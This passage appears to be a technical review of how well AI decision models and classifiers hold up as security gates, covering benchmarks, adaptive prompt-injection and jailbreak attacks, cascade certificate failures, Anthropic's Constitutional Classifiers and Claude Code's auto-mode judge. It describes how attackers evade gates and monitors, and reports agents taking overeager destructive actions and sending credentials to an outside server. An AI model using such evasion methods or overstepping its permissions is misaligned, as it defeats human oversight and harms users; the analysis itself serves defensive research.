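Further training can fix much of the problem. Abnormal AI trained Kev-4B on 60,000 examples for about $200, and its recall at 99% precision rose from 7% to 66%, the highest of any model tested. But it became much worse at naming the type of attack, probably because the training examples didn't cover that question.

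The 66% figure is rough, with a 95% interval from 50% to 80%. Sonnet 5.5 with maximum effort caught 50%, and its interval overlaps with Kev-4B's. The intervals are wide because the test set had only 637 attacks and about 950 harmless emails, so a precision of 99% depends on roughly six false alarms. Abnormal AI also has an interest in these results because it has its own data for training such models, though it published the intervals that weaken its best result.

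The precision figures assume that half of all emails are attacks. If only one email in 100 were an attack, the threshold that gives 99% precision here would give 50%. A buyer therefore has to recalculate precision for the traffic the gate will receive.

Jev was the best calibrated of all the models, which shows that a well-calibrated model can still miss attacks. The test also didn't include anyone trying to fool a decision model. Its emails imitate attacks that people wrote for human recipients and older filters.

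### Jev as a detector

The tests closest to a gate's work ask a model to spot attacks on AI systems. In *Hidden Risks of Jev*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that Jev performed strongly on established test sets for prompt injection, jailbreaks, harmful content and AI-generated text. They also steered Jev towards answers they chose on three other tasks, such as rating the severity of a reported fault. Their attacks used no feedback from Jev, so a real attacker with an account could probably do better.

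These findings are compatible because a model can recognize many attacks written for other systems and still give the wrong answer to text that targets the question it has been asked.

Companies with their own security products have also tested Jev. Red Hat published *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026), which compares Jev with Red Hat's guardrails on safety performance, cost and latency. In *Jev as a judge*, Frichette and Al-Kassar (2026) of Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, evaluated how well Jev detects prompt injection. They found that text in the input could steer Jev's verdict and get past a check on risky tool use in LangChain, a toolkit for building agents.

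Snowflake, which offers several decision models to its customers, measured missed cases and false alarms on a different task, detecting sensitive information. Its 3,000 synthetic items included 750 clean ones. Jev caught 98.8% of the sensitive items but also flagged 17.9% of the clean ones. Decider-2b caught 60.9% and flagged 18.4%, and Laya caught 11.9% and flagged 8.0%. Claude Opus 5, a much larger model that writes text, caught almost all the sensitive items and flagged 0.8% of the clean ones.

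None of this text was hostile, but the same trade-off applies to a security gate. Jev's false alarm rate might be acceptable for a review queue if reviewers can handle the extra items, but not for a gate that blocks whatever it flags.

### Stability, difficulty and quality scores

In Snowflake's test of label order, described earlier, Laya changed four of its 60 answers, Opus changed one, and Jev and decider-2b changed none. A model that changed none of its 60 answers could still have a true rate of about 5%. Decider-2b had an advantage because it had trained on other questions from the same collection.

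But this kind of stability is different from resistance to attack. A developer normally writes the list of answers, so an outside attacker can't control its order. An attacker changes the text the model is supposed to judge, and searches for a change that works instead of accepting a random one.

Handling difficult decisions is different from resisting attacks. In Reini's test on JevBench, a public set of decisions, decider-2b answered 48 of 48 easy items correctly, 64 of 72 standard ones and 63 of 111 hard ones. This fall from 100% to 57% is a good reason not to let decider-2b approve complicated transactions alone, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker could make the model fail on an easy item. The 43% error rate on hard items also doesn't mean that 43% of attacks would succeed, because nobody chose those items to make a harmful action look safe.

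General quality indexes have the same gap. Snowflake ran 29 benchmarks from the Jev Decision Index itself and ranked its new model, Snowflake Decision, first of 72 with a score of 57.63. It left out benchmarks that the model's interface couldn't handle, such as those with more than 32 options. The score corrects for lucky guesses, so it isn't the percentage of questions the model got right. With the usual correction, a model that got 79% of yes/no questions right would score 58. The benchmarks cover reasoning, language, retrieval, tool use and creative judgment, so a high average doesn't specifically show how well a model judges hostile text.

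Other recent benchmarks also concentrate on quality. *Decision model benchmark* (Bennett, 2026), produced for a company that sells AI monitoring tools, compares eight decision models on tasks such as routing and spotting false statements. *TypedBench* (2026) measures accuracy and calibration when the wording of a question changes, including wording meant to mislead. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) compares decision models with older ways of building automated gates. It also cites an analysis of 2,170 public software projects that use Jev, which found that developers use the model for several jobs, including filtering content and selecting actions. Both of these uses can expose the model to text from strangers.

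### Attacks developed against Jev

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev against an attacker with the same black-box access as any customer. An automated search altered the input, checked how far Jev's answer had moved, and used the result to improve the next attempt. The researchers ran 12 attack methods on 862 questions from areas such as customer support, content moderation and checking an agent's actions.

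The researchers attacked only decisions that Jev had got right, and removed 28% of the altered inputs because the change might have made a different answer correct. On the remaining inputs, the attacks reversed 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions. Random variation can't explain this result, because when the researchers repeated the unaltered questions, only 4 of 2,388 answers (0.17%) were wrong.

The 46.3% figure averages attack methods of very different strength, so it depends on which ones the researchers included. Small wording changes reversed 13.4% of correct decisions, prompt injection and similar planted instructions reversed 76.6%, and text that tried to influence the judgment without containing an instruction reversed 67.5%. A filter that detects only planted instructions would miss much of that last group.

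Changing the order of the answers reversed 2.4% of decisions, even though the attacker could search for the worst order. So Jev is stable under the change that Snowflake tested, but this stability gave it little protection against the stronger attacks. A real attacker doesn't have to use a weak method, and 91.5% of the questions that Jev had answered correctly were vulnerable to at least one of the 12 methods.

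In a sample of 465 combinations of question and method, the adaptive search reversed 13.1% of decisions on its first attempt and 43.2% by the end. A test with one fixed attempt per question would have found less than a third of these failures.

The search was also cheap. Successful attacks from the two strongest groups needed a median of 24 queries. At 1,000 tokens per query, 24 queries to Jev would cost about a tenth of a cent, although the attacker would also have to pay for the model that proposes the changes.

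Hu and colleagues then sent the attacks, unchanged, to eight open decision models. The attacks reversed between 34.0% and 51.7% of the models' correct decisions. An attacker who adapted the text to each model would probably do better, so these figures don't establish whether the open models are harder to fool than Jev. One of the eight had the best published record for consistency under harmless rewording, and the attacks reversed 45.5% of its correct decisions.

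The attacks also reversed 46.4% of correct decisions in the older version of decider-2b and 46.0% in the newer one. The newer version had received extra reinforcement learning to improve its calibration, but this made almost no difference to how well it resisted the attacks.

The study has some weaknesses. More than two thirds of the reference answers came from Jev's own stable answers, although an audit by other models agreed with almost all of them. Language models also did most of the checking of whether an altered input still had the same correct answer. Errors in that review could move the 46.3% figure up or down, but they would have to be very common to bring it close to zero.

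### When a changed answer is not a failure

A second benchmark shows how much this review matters. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also developed attacks on Jev by changing the wording or details of inputs. At least one attack changed a correct answer on 69.7% of the items. The figure fell to 36.6% when two other language models had to recover the original answer from the altered input.

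If an edit turns a refund request into a complaint about delivery, a decision model should change its answer, and a test should not count that change as a successful attack. The check removes such cases, but it also removes valid attacks that fool both Jev and one of the checking models. When a gate guards another model, these shared failures matter most. The true figure may therefore lie between the figures with and without the check.

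One part of the test had Jev detect prompt injections, which is the job of a security gate. Even with the check, the attacks changed 77.3% of Jev's correct answers when it chose between labels and 60.0% when it gave a yes/no probability. The same attacks changed between 0% and 36% of correct answers from five other decision models. Jev's rates are higher partly because the researchers developed the attacks on Jev and then reused them on the other models. Each version of the task had at most 50 items. An attack counted if it caused any error, so the rates may combine missed injections with false alarms.

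A fairer comparison uses four prompt injections that Lan and colleagues fixed in advance, without feedback from any model. They added each one to the text under judgment and counted an item as lost if any of the four changed a correct answer. This table also gives the share of items on which the model chose the attacker's intended answer.

| Model | Any wrong answer | Attacker's intended answer |
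|---|---|---|
| Liquid D1 | 16.5% | 12.1% |
| KEV | 19.0% | 15.4% |
| Bosun | 45.9% | 39.6% |
| Jev | 46.3% | 41.9% |
| AutoTrust | 57.2% | 53.3% |
| OpenJEV | 67.2% | 62.4% |

The six models differ enough to matter to a buyer, and Jev ranks in the middle. The two best models still chose the attacker's answer on 12% to 15% of items when faced with four unadapted attempts, so none of the six seems safe to use as the only barrier before a high-stakes action.

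Resistance to one kind of attack also does not carry over to another. Lan and colleagues ran a smaller set of attacks on 30 model configurations. GLiNER2.5-Decide-340M was the hardest to fool with changes of wording, which succeeded 11.4% of the time, but prompt injections produced the attacker's intended answer 55.3% of the time. The researchers chose these attacks partly because they fooled several models, so the rates are useful for comparing threats but overestimate how often an average attack would succeed.

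Altered images can also fool decision models that accept image input. Lan and colleagues altered images almost invisibly to fool three open models whose weights they could inspect. After the check, these alterations succeeded 56% to 65% of the time on those three models and 6% to 32% of the time on four others. Readable text placed inside an image was more effective on some models. On five models, it produced the attacker's intended answer 30% to 79% of the time, even though the rest of the image still supported the right answer.

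### A study that found little hijacking

*Decision Hijacking* (2026) found Jev much harder to control. The researchers made 54,060 calls to Jev, some with attacks they had refined using its scores. They tested each selected attack with five new calls and counted it as a success only if at least three returned the attacker's intended answer. The attacks shifted Jev's probabilities but did not cause widespread hijacking.

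The stricter definition of success can't explain much of the disagreement, because the strongest method in Hu and colleagues' test produced the attacker's intended answer 92% of the time. The attacks may have been weaker. The tasks may also matter, since *Decision Hijacking* concentrates on agents choosing actions. Lan and colleagues found that rewording reversed only 3.3% of Jev's correct answers when it had to pick a software function for a request, far less than when it had to spot prompt injections.

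If the task explains the difference, that is a bad sign for security gates. The right function is often obvious from the request, but to label text "safe" or "unsafe", a model has to interpret text that may have been written to mislead it. This is still a guess, because nobody has yet run both sets of attacks on both kinds of task.

### What the attacks do at a threshold

A reversed answer does no harm if the gate assigns it low confidence and refers the question for review. Hu and colleagues tested this safeguard on questions that Jev had answered correctly and confidently. Their simulated service acted on an answer only if Jev's confidence was at least 0.8, and sent the rest to a person.

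Without an attack, 99.4% of these answers passed the threshold and all of them were right. Under attack, 41.3% of requests went to a person and 13.8% led to a wrong automatic action, so the attacks caused both forced escalation and premature acceptance. The other 44.9% still led to the right automatic action.

Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced wrong automatic actions to about 3% of attacked requests but increased the share sent to a person to 62%. These figures average over weak and strong attack methods. With the most effective method, 98.1% of the answers that passed the 0.8 threshold were wrong, so the threshold would do little to stop an attacker who used only that method.

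Some open models behaved differently. Kev-4B lost confidence more often, so it sent 49% of attacked requests to a person and acted wrongly on only 2.5%. Decider-4B stayed confident and acted wrongly on 33.3%. A company with plenty of reviewers might prefer Kev-4B, despite its poor results on Abnormal AI's emails.

Hu and colleagues also attacked a working gate in Agentgateway, an open-source program that sits between users and a language model and can use Jev to screen each request and reply. Jev rates requests from 0 to 3 for signs of a jailbreak, and the program blocks any that score 2 or more. It blocked a well-known jailbreak, which scored 2.5, in all three trials. An altered version scored below 1.9 and got through in all three, although the researchers had prepared it against a different question.

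The case proves that the failure can happen in real software, but it is a single jailbreak that the researchers selected after trying several versions. In place of a language model behind the gate, they used a small program that recorded each request and returned a fixed reply, so the test can't show whether the altered jailbreak would still have worked. Xin and colleagues found that changes that help an attack get past older filters can make it less effective against the model.

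### The results side by side

The table covers the main results. It also counts an attack as transferred if the researchers reused it on a different question.

| Model | Test | Attack | Upstream model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | Abnormal AI, emails | Fixed | Absent | Caught 7% of attacks at 99% precision, 66% after training |
| Jev | Wang and colleagues, four detection tasks | Fixed | Absent | Strong detection |
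| Jev, decider-2b, Laya | Snowflake, reordered labels | None | Absent | 0, 0 and 4 of 60 answers changed |
| decider-2b | Reini, JevBench | None | Absent | 48 of 48 easy and 63 of 111 hard items right |
| Jev | Hu and colleagues, 12 methods | Adaptive | Absent | 46.3% of correct decisions reversed |
| Eight open models | Hu and colleagues, 12 methods | Transferred | Absent | 34.0–51.7% reversed |
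| Jev in Agentgateway | Hu and colleagues, one jailbreak | Transferred | Replaced by a fixed reply | Passed in 3 of 3 trials |
| Jev | Lan and colleagues, injection detection | Adaptive | Absent | 60.0–77.3% of correct answers changed |
| Jev and five others | Lan and colleagues, prompt injection | Fixed | Absent | 16.5–67.2% of correct answers changed |
| Jev | *Decision Hijacking* | Fixed and adaptive | Absent | No widespread hijacking |

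None of these tests measured the conditional false-accept rate, because none of them first fooled an upstream model.

The published rates aren't enough to calculate how often a gate is fooled by attacks that have already fooled the upstream model. If an attack method fooled the upstream model on 20% of attempts and the gate on 46%, that conditional rate could be anything from zero to 100%.

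## Have other kinds of gatekeeper held up under attack?

Most long-studied gatekeepers failed once attackers took them into account. The main exception is a family of classifiers that Anthropic trained to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. People have broken some versions too, but it usually took tens of hours, whereas the strongest attacks on Jev needed a median of 24 queries.

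### Detectors of altered images

A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. One early remedy was to add a detector, a second model that examines the picture or the classifier's internal numbers and rejects anything that looks altered. The detector is a gate because an attack must fool both models to succeed.

The early detectors did well against the attacks that existed when they were built. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten of them with attacks that took the detector into account, and got past all ten. They only had to extend the usual method slightly. An attacker who can inspect a classifier searches for a small change to the input that produces the wrong label, and one who can also inspect the detector adds the goal of evading it to the same search. Some detectors had learned traits of particular attacks, which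 a new attack didn't have to share.

In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues got past thirteen newer defences, even though the inventors had by then started testing their own work with adaptive attacks. In 2022 Tramèr showed that anyone with a detector that resisted attacks could, in principle, turn it into a classifier that resisted changes half as large, though it would be far too slow to use. Robust classifiers have proved very hard to build, so robust detectors are unlikely to be easy, and a claim to have built one deserves some suspicion. Maleki and Adibi (2026) say in *Cascading Robustness Verification* that tailored attacks also often defeat another popular defence, training the classifier on altered images.

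The arrangement closely resembles a decision model behind a language model, but the attackers had two advantages. They could usually inspect both models, which is realistic for decider-2b but not for Jev. They could also change every pixel slightly, while someone attacking through text has to choose whole tokens. These results therefore don't reliably predict how often attacks on decision models will succeed, but they are a good reason to discount any detection rate measured only on existing attacks.

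### Two true guarantees and a false one

Some image defences come with a proof. A certifier is a program that takes a model, an input and a distance ε, and tries to prove that the model gives the same answer to every input within ε of the original. It is sound if it never certifies a false claim, even if it fails to prove some true ones.

A reason to put several models in a cascade is that one model's certifier often succeeds on an input where another's fails. The cascade returns the answer of the first model whose certifier succeeds, together with the certificate. If every certifier fails, it returns the last model's answer without one. Mangal, Wang and colleagues proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) that the cascade's certificate can be false even if every model's own certificates are true.

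For example, suppose each input is a single number, ε is 1, and two models label inputs "safe" up to a threshold and "unsafe" above it. The threshold is 5 for model A and 2 for model B. The cascade tries A first.

| Input | Model A | Model B | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | Safe, no certificate | Unsafe, certified | Unsafe, certified |
| 3.8 | Safe, certified | Unsafe, certified | Safe, certified |

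At 4.5, A's certifier fails because A's answer changes at 5, which is 0.5 away. B classifies everything from 3.5 to 5.5 as unsafe, so the cascade returns "unsafe" and certifies that no input within 1 gets a different answer. But at 3.8, which is 0.7 away, A's certifier succeeds because A classifies everything from 2.8 to 4.8 as safe, and the cascade returns "safe". Each model's own certificates still hold, since each gives the same answer to both inputs. An attacker who moves the input from 4.5 to 3.8 reverses the decision only by changing which model makes it.

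This failure requires the models to disagree. If A had called 4.5 unsafe, a sound certifier could never have certified A's "safe" answer at any point within 1 of 4.5. Mangal and colleagues built an attack that exploits this disagreement. It picks a model that disagrees with the cascade's answer and searches near the original input for one that this model will answer. It also tries the last model, since the cascade uses that model when every certifier fails.

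The attack was tested on cascades that other researchers had trained to recognize handwritten digits and small photographs. In the worst case, a cascade was supposedly both right and certified on 97% of the test images, but the attack cut its accuracy to 11%. Under attack, the cascades were almost always less accurate than the guaranteed minimum for their best single model. A weighted vote among the models can have a sound certificate, but it works well only if the models differ enough for combining them to help and still agree often enough for their shared answer to win the vote.

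Decision models don't come with certificates like these, so the 11% figure can't be applied to Jev. The same reasoning still applies, because a threshold also switches between models. Suppose a company has checked that its strong model refuses a certain harmful request in every wording. If a new wording raises the gate's score for the cheap model's draft from 0.79 to 0.81, and the threshold is 0.80, the system sends the cheap model's draft. The company's finding about the strong model is still true, but it gives no protection here because the answer came from the cheap model.

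### Several proofs about one model

Checking in stages can be perfectly safe if every check is a proof about the same model. Maleki and Adibi keep one network fixed and try several verifiers on it in order, starting with the one that needs the least compute. They accept the first valid certificate and move on to the next verifier only if the previous one fails.

Let m be the largest lead that any wrong label can gain over the network's chosen label when an attacker changes the input by no more than ε. If m is negative, no attack within that distance can change the answer. Calculating m exactly takes too long for large networks, so each verifier calculates an upper limit L on m instead. If L is negative, m must be negative too.

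Suppose m is −0.8. A verifier that uses little compute might give an upper limit of +0.3, which proves nothing, while one that uses more might give −0.2, which proves that the answer is safe from attack. The first result isn't evidence against the second, because the first limit was simply too loose. No verifier can certify a vulnerable answer, so accepting a certificate from any of them adds no risk.

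On handwritten digits, the slow verifier alone certified 22% of inputs in 156 minutes. With a fast verifier in front of it, the pair certified 36% in 72 minutes. Coverage rose because the slow verifier often failed to reach a solution in practice, though in theory it should certify every input the fast one does.

Decision models can't be combined in this way, because a score of 0.99 is an estimate that may be wrong. Suppose three gates each accept 10% of bad outputs, and their errors are independent. A system that releases an output if any one of them accepts it will release

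1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

of the bad ones. The rule that makes the verifiers faster at no risk would nearly triple the false-accept rate of these gates.

### Classifiers that guard one subject

The strongest evidence in favour of gates comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A team at Anthropic trained language models to flag content that could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. The team began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and block. The rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry, for instance, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals.

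A language model without safety training then wrote requests and replies for each category. Software translated and reworded these examples and applied known jailbreak techniques to them, and another model invented new attacks. The training data also included many harmless requests, to limit false blocks.

The first system had two classifiers. One read the user's request. The other read the reply as the main model wrote it, and after every token it scored how likely the complete reply was to be harmful. If the score crossed a threshold, the system stopped the reply.

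Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions on a subject. About 183 people actively took part over two months, for an estimated 4,720 hours. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply.

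That prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical to deploy. An improved version used smaller classifiers and focused on chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports an automated test with 10,000 generated jailbreaks, in which this version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

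Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demo for a week. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. By then, the 339 participants who had passed at least one question had spent about 3,700 hours on the demo. An automated grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough to count, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

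These results allow a rough estimate of the conditional false-accept rate, which none of the tests of decision models provides. A jailbreak that works on the guarded model should also work on the unguarded one, since the classifiers only block content. So the classifiers let through 4.4 of every 86 working attacks, or about 5%.

A second estimate comes from a sample of the prompts that people wrote during the two-month contest. About 14% of these worked on the safety-trained model alone, 2% with the request classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Together, the classifiers let through about 4% of the attacks that worked on the model alone. The request classifier missed one in seven, and the reply classifier missed one in four of those that were left. The reply classifier may have missed a larger share because attacks that get past the first check are harder to catch, or because it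 was weaker.

The 14% is low because people reworded the questions so heavily to avoid the classifiers that the answers were often of little use. Xin and colleagues saw the same trade-off with older filters.

### What the second generation can see

The first system's weakness was that each classifier saw only half of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which the request looked harmless to one classifier and the reply looked harmless to the other, although the two were plainly harmful together. These disguises also made the model perform worse. One attack cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

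Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request and judges the reply repeatedly as it grows. They didn't have to train a new model, because the old request classifier worked well in this role. But it was larger than the old reply classifier and had to read every reply, so the safeguards used 50% more compute.

A two-stage cascade reduced the computation needed. A small classifier checks every exchange, and a larger one checks only those that the small one flags. A flag from the small classifier isn't enough to cause a refusal, so the developers can set that classifier to flag far more exchanges than are harmful.

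The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which reads the internal numbers that Claude produces anyway while it writes. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results, which costs almost nothing. If the total is high enough, a larger classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

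The probe therefore reads data that the user never sees and can't edit directly. Anthropic argues that tricking Claude into a harmful reply is easier than controlling the internal numbers behind it. The probe's scores also overlapped less with the larger classifier's scores than the small classifier's scores did, even though all three learned from much the same examples. So a check's independence can depend as much on what it reads as on who trained it.

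The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Added compute, relative to the first design | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
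| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Screening exchanges with the probe first saves money. Anthropic says the final system would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. In a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier.

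The gain in robustness is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues rank the final system first, with one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. At the first design's rate, that many queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The prizes, the questions and the guarded model also changed between some of the tests. It is safer to conclude that the final system uses far less compute than the first and shows no sign of being weaker.

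Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Nobody found one for the two-stage cascade during its own prize contest either, but experts outside the contest then did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The final system's record may partly reflect who has tried to break it so far.

As in any cascade, an attack that keeps the first score low never reaches the larger classifier. On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier contests, the probe alone let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly as few as the larger classifier, but those attackers weren't trying to fool a probe.

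These gates are a much closer comparison than the image detectors, since they are language models, or parts of one, that turn text into a score. But they cover a narrow subject, and their developers trained them on a huge number of attacks, while a company that buys a decision model usually just writes a question. Extra training made Kev-4B far better at catching attacks in Abnormal AI's email test, so training may explain much of the difference here too. The contestants also had less feedback to learn from, because they could find out only whether a reply got through and whether it was detailed enough to count, while anyone with a Jev account can see how far each change moves the probability.

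### Is it the model or the gate?

A system's good results may come mostly from the model behind the gate. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that, on a public test of prompt injection against agents, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. After 100 adaptive attempts, the success rate was 5% to 6%, a little over half of what 100 independent attempts would give. These figures measure how well the agent resists being hijacked, so they don't show how often a gate would catch a hijacked agent.

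According to the same account, about 17% of "overeager" actions get past auto mode, a gate in Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would allow, for example by deleting something that seemed to be in the way. The test involved no attacker. It covered only 52 real actions, of which about nine got through, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 8% to 30%. The gate's 17% can't be meaningfully compared with the model's 0.1%, because the two tests have almost nothing in common.

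Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later test of agents with and without their gates, which the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded on Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Even without any gate, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The gate had almost nothing to catch, so the results are much better evidence about the models than about auto mode. Trajectory Labs had also refined the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7.

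The gate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had more attacks to stop. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time (137 successes) with no gate and 5.83% of the time (42 successes) with a gate called Auto-review. This implies that Auto-review let through about 31% of the attacks that would have worked without it. The estimate is rough because the two results come from separate runs. Anthropic also chose to publish a comparison in which its rival does worse, and it notes that OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. Still, this is one of the few published estimates of a conditional false-accept rate for a gate on a current agent, and it is much higher than the 4% to 5% for Anthropic's weapons classifiers.

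### A judge that doesn't read the agent's explanation

Auto mode also tests how to protect a language model that acts as a judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges each risky action in up to two stages. The first stage answers yes or no in a single token, which makes it very close to a decision model. Its instructions are to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reasons through the same case in writing and can overrule it.

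| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real ones) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real ones) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic ones) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also let through about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. In Han's calculations, a bad output has to pass every check, so each extra check can only make it harder to get through. In auto mode, an action needs approval from just one stage, so the second stage can only add misses. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because users would switch off a gate that blocked one harmless action in twelve.

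The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. Hiding the explanations prevents a misguided agent from using them to persuade the judge, a weakness that *Gaming the Judge* found in other model judges. Hiding the files and web pages keeps most prompt injections from reaching the judge. A separate probe scans that material before the agent reads it.

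Anthropic's judge did worse on the overeager actions when it was also given the explanations and the material from files and web pages. A judge given only the actions missed the fewest of them, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The weapons classifiers, by contrast, improved when they were given more text. The difference probably lies in who could tamper with the extra text and whether the judge needed it. A disguised reply can be understood only alongside the request, but sending passwords to a stranger looks wrong regardless of which web page suggested it.

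In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge recognized the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a piece of work hasn't agreed to have the work's history overwritten.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later attacked the judge by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions. Anthropic strengthened the judge, mainly by giving it more facts about the system it was protecting, and reports that the judge's overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Apollo had kept secret, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the examples Apollo had shared. The test did not measure how the judge would do against someone who adapts to the new version.

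Human reviewers did far worse than the judge in another of Anthropic's tests. A research firm slipped one dangerous command into the work of each of 1,053 paid testers, who blocked 13.6% of these commands. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had blocked only six of the 116 that auto mode missed, so human review after auto mode would have added very little. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful when their own files are at stake.

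A judge that relies on the user's wishes is vulnerable when the user unknowingly submits the attack. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting hostile instructions into Claude Code, and Claude sent login credentials to an outside server in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that a classifier had nothing unusual to detect, since the request came from the user, and that only limits on which files and servers the agent can reach would have stopped the attack. Auto mode now refuses to send secrets outside even when the user asks, so a user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

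## What makes a gate harder to fool along with the models before it?

A gate is harder to fool along with the models before it if it judges evidence the attacker can't write, and if fixed rules limit what its approval can do. A gate built on a different kind of model stops many attacks, but far fewer when the attacker knows about the gate.

The table lists each measure with the causes of joint failure it helps counter: shared input, a misleading draft, shared lineage and unfamiliar input. The third column shows whether each recommendation rests on experiments or on engineering judgment.

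| Measure | Route it narrows | Basis | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence the attacker can't write | Shared input, misleading draft | Experiments without adaptive attackers | The gate loses context |
| Policy kept apart from untrusted text | Shared input | Experiments with fixed attacks | Some honest tasks may fail |
| Different model family | Shared lineage | Experiments on ordinary errors and transferred attacks | A second supplier |
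| Adversarial training | Unfamiliar input | Experiments with adaptive attackers, mostly on images | Many example attacks, some accuracy |
| Second opinion on risky cases | Unfamiliar input | Experiments, few of them with attackers | Time and money |
| Limits on retries and escalations | None, but they shorten the attacker's search | Simulation and engineering judgment | Honest users reach the limits too |
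| Blocking when the gate fails or is unsure | None, but it removes an easy bypass | Engineering judgment | Delays during outages |
| Fixed permissions | All four, for forbidden actions | Experiments with fixed attacks | Someone has to write complete rules |

### Hiding the attacker's text from the gate

In the payout example, the gate read the customer's own message. A gate could instead read account records, the user's original task, and a record of where each piece of information came from. This keeps planted instructions and a misled agent's explanations away from the gate, as Anthropic does with auto mode's judge. Anthropic's test of that choice had no attacker, so it supports the design only indirectly.

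This protection also deprives the gate of context, and some requests make sense only alongside the text that the design hides. Developers also have to check who can write each field. An order record may include a delivery note that the customer typed, and a product page may include text from an outside seller. Even the user's original task is safe evidence only if the user is honest and hasn't pasted in someone else's instructions.

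If the gate must read untrusted text, developers can at least keep that text separate from the policy. Microsoft's *The Agentic Gatekeeper* (2026) shows how to do this with Microsoft-Decision-1. The gate receives the user's task, the material the agent has read, and the proposed action in separate labeled fields, so it can judge whether the action follows from the task or only from the material. Hostile text in one of the fields can still influence the gate's answer. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) explains that a language model processes trusted and untrusted text in the same way, so separating them inside a prompt is not a complete security boundary.

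Such separation helped only partly in one experiment. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) gave two small Qwen2.5 models 13 office and industrial tasks with hostile instructions planted in the material. They tested each defence against 156 attacks per model. Adding a warning to the prompt and putting marks around the untrusted text reduced how often the smaller model proposed the attacker's action from 67% of runs to 47%, and how often the larger one did from 86% to 42%.

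Adding a detector to the marked text brought the shares down to 12% and 0%. The detector was the same Qwen model with different instructions, so shared lineage didn't prevent it from working here. But the attacks were fixed, and nobody adapted them to beat the detector. The smaller model also completed only 37% of its honest tasks with the detector, compared with 50% without a defence, though with 78 honest runs per defence, that difference could be chance.

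Stronger forms of separation take away abilities instead of adding labels. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes several. In one, only a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text, and it answers questions from the part of the system that plans the work. In another, the system revokes the dangerous tools at or before the moment the agent first reads untrusted text. An email assistant under this rule can safely read a hostile message but can't send a reply in the same session.

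The agent must also be unable to change the policy. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* includes a case in which an injection makes an agent change a setting and then run a command that the system would otherwise have denied.

### Is a different architecture enough?

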